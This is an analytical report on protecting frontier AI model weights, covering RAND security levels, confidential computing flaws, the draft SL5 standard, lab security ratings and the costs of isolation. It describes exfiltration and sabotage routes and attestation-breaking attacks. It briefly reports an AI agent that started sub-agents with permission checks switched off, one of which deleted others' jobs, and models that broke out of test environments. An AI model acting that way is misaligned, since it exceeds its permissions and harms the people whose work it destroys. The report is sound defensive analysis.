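Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for amateurs, professionals and criminals but higher for at least one class of state operation. RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level where the attack it counters scored above 1, so measures against these eight routes start only at SL4 or SL5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered these routes. RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another; even the best protection against malicious code, for example, won't stop a bribed administrator.

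### Fewer copies, fewer people, narrower access

A lab can't protect copies of its weights that it has lost track of. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token gave access to far more than its creator had intended. At SL3, RAND wants labs to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less sensitive work or shared with other companies. Sharing is risky because one program may be able to read data that another leaves in memory, possibly including weights. In January 2024 researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let a malicious program do this on graphics chips.

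RAND would also limit how many people have access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own programs on them through a server that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. Some experts thought a lab couldn't protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Narrow interfaces ease the conflict between restricting access and letting researchers work, because a researcher who can do the work without reading the weights doesn't need direct access to them.

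Customers only need to send and receive text, but researchers who want to train the model further need more access. RAND suggests two functions that would let them do this without seeing the weights. One passes data through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other takes corrections to those results and passes them back through the model.

Such functions need careful design. If one returned the weight at a given position, a short program could call it repeatedly and copy the whole model. A function that let researchers define their own measure of the model's error would be almost as bad, since an engineer could write a measure that revealed the weights. RAND wants the security team to review every function for ways to extract the weights, even if none copies them outright.

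Some research can't be done through a narrow interface. For this work, RAND proposes a room with isolated computers, where engineers can run any program and read anything but can't bring in or take out electronic devices. The room is secure only because nobody can memorise or write down terabytes of numbers, and it would be expensive to provide for a large research team.

Two people must approve every change to sensitive code, which protects against one dishonest employee or a hijacked account. The rule fails if the system has an emergency shortcut. Experts told RAND that even in well-protected systems, some people in IT or legal departments have "break glass" access to all the encryption keys, and some of those departments know little about computer security.

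SL3 also covers suppliers, including those that provide air conditioning. The theft of customers' financial details on Aschenbrenner's list was from Target, an American retail chain, and the attackers got in using the network access of its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, labs can't rely on software for the most critical protections, because a state may have a zero-day for any program. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and specialised devices handle every connection to the weights. Hardware also protects the access logs, so an intruder who controls the software can't erase the evidence the way Volt Typhoon did in several attacks. Employees with access to the weights use computers that can do very little, which leaves an attacker fewer programs to exploit. Specialists audit the source code of the hardware, and the lab checks how its suppliers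 built their software. RAND also recommends that labs vet their investors, who could use their influence to get access.

The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is then

0.5² = 25% at SL3

0.5⁴ ≈ 6% at SL4

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4% at SL5

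These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, an attacker only has to compromise that account.

SL5 requires a completely isolated network for all weights that customers are not using. Nobody may work on this network unsupervised. Key components need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the hardware does what its design specifies. To protect against side-channel attacks, the equipment adds noise and delays, and the model takes the same time over every answer so that attackers can't learn anything from its speed.

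Two of the SL5 rules make it harder to recover from mistakes and breakdowns. If staff lose an encryption key, they cannot recover the data, because a recovery system would give a thief another way in. If an important service on the isolated network breaks down, staff are not allowed to connect outside equipment to repair it. This stops attackers from breaking a service on purpose to provoke a connection, but it could leave a training cluster idle for days.

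RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A lab would have much more trouble protecting its weights from its own government. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the machine at that moment can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip keep the decrypted data in a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read.

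The lab must also verify that the protected area is running the right program, using a check called attestation. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A separate server checks the signature and the fingerprint before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. If an intruder has changed the program, the fingerprint will be different and the server will not release the key.

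RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the most promising next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) found that it still fell short of what SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, protection of the AI chip's memory depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose weights on the AI chip.

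Commercial confidential computing products are also not designed to withstand someone who can tamper with the hardware. In 2025 university researchers published several such attacks. In one, TEE.fail, they attached an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted data passing through, and worked out the secret keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass the check and receive the key to the weights. The attacker has to reach the server first, but a state can bribe a technician to get access. Confidential computing therefore makes guards and locked racks more important, because its protection depends on keeping attackers away from the hardware.

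An intruder may be able to steal data without breaking the protection. Attestation confirms that a program is the approved one, but the approved program may contain a mistake that leaks data. An intruder might also combine permitted operations that are harmless alone but together reveal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The chip's software could refuse any unapproved sequence of operations, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check those thoroughly. It is still uncertain whether either would work for training and research as labs actually do them.

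For SL5, the AI chips would have to control access to their own memory, encrypt the data they exchange with one another, and detect tampering, perhaps erasing their secrets in response. A lab can't add these features to chips it has already bought, so it has to agree on them with the manufacturer during the design phase, years before delivery.

### The first SL5 standard

Because of such delays, the first draft of the SL5 standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, mainly covers measures that labs have to plan years ahead. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, and lists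 only the requirements that SL5 adds.

It divides a lab's protected computers into two areas. The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, though it can link several of the lab's own sites. Inside it are weight enclaves, which contain the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run or study a model. Each enclave must fit in one building. Only tested and signed code may run there, so a researcher can't write a few lines and try them out immediately.

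This would be a serious obstacle for a lab whose AI models write and run thousands of experiments, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They therefore let those experiments run outside the enclaves, on closely confined machines in the wider SL5 network, without the full human review. An experiment that goes wrong there can't read the weights directly.

Encrypted links connect the sites. Each link has two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Two enclaves may not have a direct network connection. If one has to send another more data than its outgoing limit allows, someone must carry the data there on an encrypted drive.

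That rule could make it impossible to train one model in several data centres. The sites have to exchange updates constantly so that their copies of the model don't drift apart. If a courier takes a one-terabyte drive from one site to another every day, the average speed is respectable:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 Mbit/s

With daily exchanges, each site would have to train for a day without the other's latest updates. The draft mentions such exchanges only as a speculative idea. If they don't work, the lab has to fit the whole training run into one building or find a connection it can trust to withstand attack by a state.

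The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have no windows unless safety rules require them, and people enter through a small space with two doors that never open at the same time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. The racks that hold the weights need metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. One reason is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through its computer's emissions.

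Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter these areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. They fill in a questionnaire modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the lab checks them again every 13 months. But a company can check only the records that private employers may legally see, which, according to the draft, may not be enough against a state. In a talk before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that government clearances take too long for the AI industry. By her informal estimate, a very large share of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and some hold positions nobody else could fill. The draft does not settle how to screen these employees, or how far US state privacy laws, such as California's, let a lab monitor its staff.

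Later versions of the draft are supposed to show how SL5 relates to the government's rules for secret systems, and will probably add measures against AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. The draft doesn't yet specify how low the limits on outgoing data should be. It also lets a lab's security chief certify the lab's own buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Microsoft's failure to enforce its own login rules shows why an outside inspector would be better.

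### What has to cross the boundary of a training cluster

Even a fully isolated cluster needs deliveries. Suppose a lab trains a trillion-parameter model in one building with no outside connection. The table combines measures from RAND and from Thiergart and colleagues with ordinary precautions.

| What crosses | Direction | What an attacker could do | How the lab can narrow the crossing | What risk remains |
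|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | Add examples that give the model a hidden weakness | Hold the data in a separate area, screen it, and have people review suspicious items | Current screening misses skilled attackers |
| Code | In | Hide a back door in a program the lab uses | Use little outside code; require tests, two approvals and a signature | Reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw |
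| Updates | In | Poison an update that the supplier then signs | Try each update on separate machines first | Known flaws stay open during the tests |
| Measurements and logs | Out | Hide weights among the numbers | Send summaries through a slow hardware link | Passwords and ideas still fit |
| Checkpoints and finished weights | Out, rarely | Steal the copy on the way or at its destination | Encrypt the drive, send the key separately, have two people carry it | The destination may be less secure |
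| Staff | In and out | Recruit or threaten someone | Ban devices, make people work in pairs | People remember what they saw |
| Spare and broken parts | In and out | Install a modified chip; recover data from a discarded disk | Inspect new parts, destroy old storage on site | Tampering at the factory is hard to find |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the lab saves during training so that it can resume after a breakdown. Checkpoints are as valuable as the finished weights, but they rarely need to leave the building. The lab can keep backups in a second room there, at the risk that a fire destroys both the originals and the backups.

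Training is well suited to an air gap because nearly all the data flows inwards and most of it isn't urgent. GPT-4's training data reportedly came to more than 10 terabytes, which would fit on a few drives. The lab can spend weeks checking the drives before training starts. Instead of carrying drives, it can use a one-way link, whose hardware can't send anything back.

Much less has to come out. Suppose the engineers want 10,000 measurements a minute from the training run, at four bytes each:

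10,000 × 4 bytes × 525,600 minutes ≈ 21 gigabytes a year

An intruder who replaced every measurement with stolen weights would need almost 48 years to send a one-terabyte model. If the engineers could manage with one set of measurements an hour, the theft would take 60 times as long.

A service for customers can't work this way because it has to accept questions from millions of strangers, answer within seconds, and send far too much data for a slow link. Thiergart called it an open question whether a lab could run models for customers at SL5. RAND suggests developing a sealed device that holds the weights and accepts only a few kinds of request, like those that banks and other companies use to protect encryption keys.

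Until such a device exists, a released model will need at least one copy outside the air gap, and a thief will target that copy. Isolation therefore best protects unreleased models, which distillation can't copy either.

Training is harder to isolate when a model learns by using websites or online programs, because the lab has to build copies of them inside the cluster and keep those copies up to date. Each new copy brings in more outside code.

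Isolation can still limit the damage when malicious code gets in. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, which many labs use to train models. The component stole data from the computers that installed it. It could have run on an isolated cluster too, but it would have had no connection to send the data out.

Stuxnet showed that sabotage doesn't require a way to get data out. A saboteur could poison the training data or cause small errors that waste months of computing before anyone notices. They could also attack the power and cooling outside the boundary, as Gladstone AI has warned. Thiergart thinks states will have much stronger reasons for sabotage once AI models do most AI research, because a few lost weeks could then decide who leads. This is speculative, but she makes a sound point that sabotage would remain attractive even to a country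 that had caught up. Such a country would have less need to steal the weights but could still gain from delaying a rival.

To detect sabotage, a lab can train small models on samples of new data before using the rest, and repeat some calculations on different machines to compare the results. But a small model may not show a weakness that appears only in a large one. The SL5 draft also says there is no reliable way to find data poisoned by a skilled attacker.

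### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

People who work on an isolated cluster still know its methods when they leave, and internal documents, chats and code also contain them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes by which such algorithmic secrets could leak. The experts they consulted rated many of the human and organisational routes as highly feasible even for amateurs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Protecting insights also requires suitable protection for the weights, since someone who steals a model can learn some of the methods behind it. A lab can choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

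The main defence is to divide knowledge among people, so that fewer of them know a complete method. One team might know how the lab selects its data, and another how it rewards the model during training, while only a small group knows how the two fit together. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each person who knows the complete method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak within the year is then

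1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% if 200 people know it

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% if 20 people know it

By Aschenbrenner's highest estimate, secrecy would have to last four years. Even the group of 20 would have a 55% chance of a leak in that time. The true risk per person is unknown and surely varies, but a large research group would need very discreet members to keep a secret that long.

Dividing knowledge also slows research, because people can't build on ideas they haven't heard of. Thiergart believes that the strict separation common in secret government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the conflict between security and productivity is worse for ideas than for weights. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers would work in shielded rooms, be vetted to government standards, and accept limits on their travel and on whom they talk to. These rules would affect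 almost every conversation about research, whereas a lab can put weights behind a narrow interface without changing most people's working day.

ISL3 requires much less. The lab classifies its information by sensitivity, separates its networks accordingly, and sets up a programme to detect insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a normal company could probably manage this. These measures would have made Linwei Ding's uploads harder, or at least easier to notice. But ISL3 is designed to stop criminals and insiders, so a lab would still have little protection against a state that patiently cultivates one of its researchers.

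A lab could reserve the strictest rules for its few most valuable discoveries and relax them once competitors have caught up. This would spare most researchers from those rules, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that protecting a few discoveries is enough, because important ideas spread easily. The lab would also have to recognise a discovery's value before people had discussed it widely. And researchers who leave take what they know with them, even if the lab cancels their logins and holds them to a confidentiality agreement.

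## Where the labs stand and whether state-proof security is worth its cost

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with security assessments of the companies. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminals and insiders. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Neither company has published the assessments, so outsiders don't know who carried them out or which measures were missing.

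Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said much the same on the record. She told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA before she became deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Her remark is about the labs' effort and doesn't confirm the rating.

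According to Protothema, Anthropic replied that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and that government and industry have to cooperate on it as a matter of national security. OpenAI said model security was a main priority and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company, as reported, disputed the rating. The rating is also believable because Anthropic had admitted in August that its defences would not stop a determined state.

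### Which attackers the labs plan for

According to a security blogger's analysis, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that attack with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic admits in its *Risk Report* (2026) that no leading AI developer, itself included, can stop such attackers yet.

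In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, defining them as people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Joshua Schulte, who stole from the CIA, and Peter Williams, who stole from Trenchant, had that kind of access to their employers' tools. The standard would therefore not cover a state that recruited one well-placed engineer, even if it never used an exploit.

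Anthropic lists ten controls, some of which address failures seen in the cases at Microsoft and elsewhere. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen login token works. The cloud systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, and only approved programs may run on protected machines. The list also includes hardware security keys, two-person approval for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data. These measures are sensible, but the public version of the report blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. An outsider can't tell, for instance, whether two-person approval has an emergency shortcut.

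Two incidents in the report show that such controls can miss something. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get any model weights.

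In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so Anthropic discovered them only because of the damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but rud.is notes that the company's monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. An intruder who copied files without deleting anything might have gone unnoticed for longer.

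Anthropic loosened its formal security promises in 2026. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, once a model reached a dangerous capability, according to Anthropic's announcement of the new version. The rewritten policy, most recently Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include roughly RAND's SL4. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic argues that one company may be unable to meet the highest levels alone, and it cites RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible. That is a fair reason to drop a promise of SL5 but a weaker one for SL4, which RAND did not rule out.

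OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable documents. The table uses the 2025 versions of both.

| Document | What it plans for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as described in August 2026 | Criminals, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states with new zero-day chains |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Layered defences, restricted access and outside audits for models with High capability | No RAND level or class of state attacker; security for models with Critical capability still to be specified |
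| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | SL2 for models that greatly help hackers, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that could automate it | Top-priority state operations, at every level |

OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company will halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI therefore considers the model able to attack well-defended systems, but if the December assessment is right, the defences protecting it are designed to stop criminals.

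Google DeepMind is the clearest about how its security levels relate to RAND's, but the SL2 it recommends for a model that finds vulnerabilities looks low. RAND designed SL2 against professional hackers of modest means, whereas the most likely thief of such a model is an intelligence service. The framework lists recommended levels but doesn't describe what Google has built. Google may exceed those recommendations, since it rebuilt its internal access after Operation Aurora, but no rating comparable to the December one is public.

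### The delayed training run

Anthropic delayed a major training run by at least six weeks, partly for security reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the same two reasons, citing the Associated Press. The Israeli news site ynet also reports the delay, citing a company spokesman. All these accounts rely on Anthropic, the only party that knows its original schedule.

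Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued. It also says he promised to extend the delay if progress fell short by January, but no outsider can enforce that promise.

The company used the time to make changes that match parts of RAND's higher levels. It set up tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps write. This reduces the danger of a poisoned update, but fewer people have tested the new code. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Anthropic had announced some cheaper steps in 2025, including sweeping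 its offices for hidden listening devices and setting several clearance levels for staff, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*.

A six-week delay is substantial by the company's own estimate. Amodei puts the distance between leading American labs at a few months. If that means four months, Anthropic gave up about a third of such a lead. A company that wanted only good publicity could have found an easier way to get it, so the delay is decent evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, though it doesn't show how much safer the weights now are.

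### What governments require and offer

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the advanced AI it buys, covering theft, tampering, insider threats and supply-chain risks. The department can enforce them through its contracts, so a lab that sells nothing to the military could ignore them. The act also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write voluntary guidance on protecting advanced AI against theft and sabotage by states.

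The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models) to help developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, which a private lab could also adopt. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies need more than this, including specialised security staff and classified assessments of the threat. Without such assessments, a lab can't easily design defences against methods that the government keeps secret.

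California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a lab could comply by describing SL2 and maintaining it. Developers have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a lab would not have to report that an intelligence service had quietly copied a model and used it for research. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

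thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy the California law and another that reflects what it really does. If labs treat the legal document as paperwork, regulators will learn less from it than the law intended.

The EU asks for more in this respect. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they agree to name the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders, and to report serious security breaches, such as a theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of them. But "adequate" is open to interpretation, and thefts that companies don't notice won't be reported.

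None of these rules requires a lab to reach SL4 or SL5. Anthropic has asked Congress for stricter rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats weights and training infrastructure as targets for well-resourced states. According to The Decoder, the paper's proposals include mandatory security requirements and reporting of serious incidents within 15 days. A company that already spends heavily on security would gain if its rivals had to do the same, but that is no objection to the proposals if the security is needed.

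Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but according to thezvi they have not fully done so, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Outside inspection also adds a security risk, since each inspector is another person a foreign service could recruit. Regulators could reduce that risk by sending a few inspectors with government clearances and letting them examine controls and logs without access to the weights.

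### Whether a lab could reach SL5

The SL5 Task Force thinks labs can reach this level by 2028 or 2029, mostly with methods that secret government facilities already use. It argues for starting early because protected chips and shielded buildings take years to prepare. Labs that wait until they are clearly a state's first priority will be several years late.

Past breaches support the sceptics among RAND's experts, who doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Stuxnet reached isolated controllers at Natanz, agent.btz got onto classified American networks, and the CIA lost its hacking tools from a separate internal network. Weights are also harder to guard than a document in a safe, because computers must read the file whenever the model is in use.

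The CIA's failure, at least, came from lax everyday security, so it is weak evidence about a well-run system. The labs' record is more worrying. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to be confined, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents partly a failure of operational security. KTVU reported that Meta had a similar incident after a misconfiguration in a test by Irregular, an AI security company. These environments were far less strict than an SL5 cluster, and physically disconnecting a system is more reliable than depending on correct settings. Still, companies that twice lost track of a connection would need practice before they should be trusted to run an air gap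 for years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights of a well-protected lab. The chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% over five years

1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 7% over four months

The sceptics are probably right about five years. A lab has a much easier task if it only has to protect each model until it is out of date, provided it removes intruders between models. Intruders who stayed as long as those at F5 could copy one new model after another. Searching for intruders, replacing keys and rebuilding machines before each large training run would therefore do more for a lab than further protecting old files.

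Better security would reduce the number of attackers even if it did not stop the best operations. A lab at SL4 should stop most OC4 operations, so a state would have to use one of its few OC5 operations for the theft, and many states could not mount one. There is therefore still a case for moving from SL3 to SL4 even if SL5 proves impossible.

### What isolation costs

Rosen named the main drawbacks as isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the development of models. Nobody has published how much slower an isolated lab would work, but a rough calculation can show how much of a slowdown would be too much.

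Suppose isolation slows research by 10%. In a year the lab loses 1.2 months of progress. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so take nine, and suppose that a theft would wipe out all of it. Isolation then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least

1.2 ÷ 9 ≈ 13 percentage points

If a theft would shorten the lead by only four months, the figure rises to 30 points, and a slowdown of 30% would triple either figure. The calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, such as using it to find vulnerabilities. Counting that harm would make isolation more worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the thief can use everything it steals, although American export rules keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies.

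A single lab would lose those 1.2 months to American rivals who may be only a few months behind, while the benefit of keeping its weights from China would go largely to the country as a whole. A lab acting in its own interest would therefore adopt less security than the United States would want, which is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require state-proof security. A common rule would leave the American labs in the same order, though all of them would lose time against Chinese labs that don't have to follow it.

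Labs can also isolate only some of their work. Long training runs tolerate isolation much better than daily experiments do. Anthropic takes this approach, with restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. These clusters won't protect ideas that staff discuss outside them, which is presumably why the company plans to move more research inside.

A lab can start an SL5 programme with shielded buildings and better chips, which cost money early but don't slow research, and postpone escorts and the ban on direct connections, which slow it every day. This is the order planned in the SL5 draft. The money is wasted if the threat never grows, but this seems a reasonable expense for companies that already spend billions on computing.

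### How quickly stolen weights lose value

One objection is that the weights may not be worth so much protection. Chinese companies can train their own models on the answers of American ones, and anyone can download open models, whose developers publish the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best models of any kind by about four months. If so, a spy who steals a newly released model gains about four months on someone who waits for an open model to match it.

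Amodei has given different figures. In December he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, but he had earlier said that distillation can bring China to "within a few months" of the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Each figure suits the argument he was making, since a long lead suggests that American labs have time to slow down and a short one supports his call to ban large-scale distillation. Epoch has less at stake, but it measures performance on tests, and a distilled model may do better on tests than in unfamiliar work. The four-month figure therefore probably understates what a thief would gain in practice.

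The estimate also starts from the day a model becomes public. A thief who gets in earlier gains the time before release as well, but loses the time needed to copy the file:

months gained ≈ months before release + 4 − months needed to copy

A spy who starts on the day of release and has to send out the 125-gigabyte reduced copy at 50 gigabytes a month gains only a month and a half. One who carries out a copy on a drive four months before release gains eight months. A limit on outgoing data removes most of the value of the first theft without preventing it, but does nothing to stop the second.

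Labs are also withholding more models. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models in late 2026 because they did not meet its safety standards, according to Sambad English. This is good for safety, but each month of delay makes a stolen copy more valuable, since competitors can't distil an unreleased model. rud.is reports that Anthropic also sees weight theft becoming relatively more attractive as it makes distillation harder and checks customers more strictly. The argument that distillation makes theft pointless therefore gets weaker as labs get better at preventing distillation.

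Stolen weights also come without the owner's restrictions. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations may use. Separate programs block more of Fable's dangerous answers, so someone who stole only its weights would have Mythos 5. The same blogger thinks that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, is equally capable, which would make the theft nearly worthless, but he gives no test results.

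Some of what a lab holds can keep its value longer than a model does, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December, which could stay useful for years. Sabotage of a training run also does harm even if the model would soon have lost its value. Both are better reasons for SL5 than protecting the weights of a model already on sale, for which a lab could reasonably settle for SL4 and a tight limit on outgoing data.
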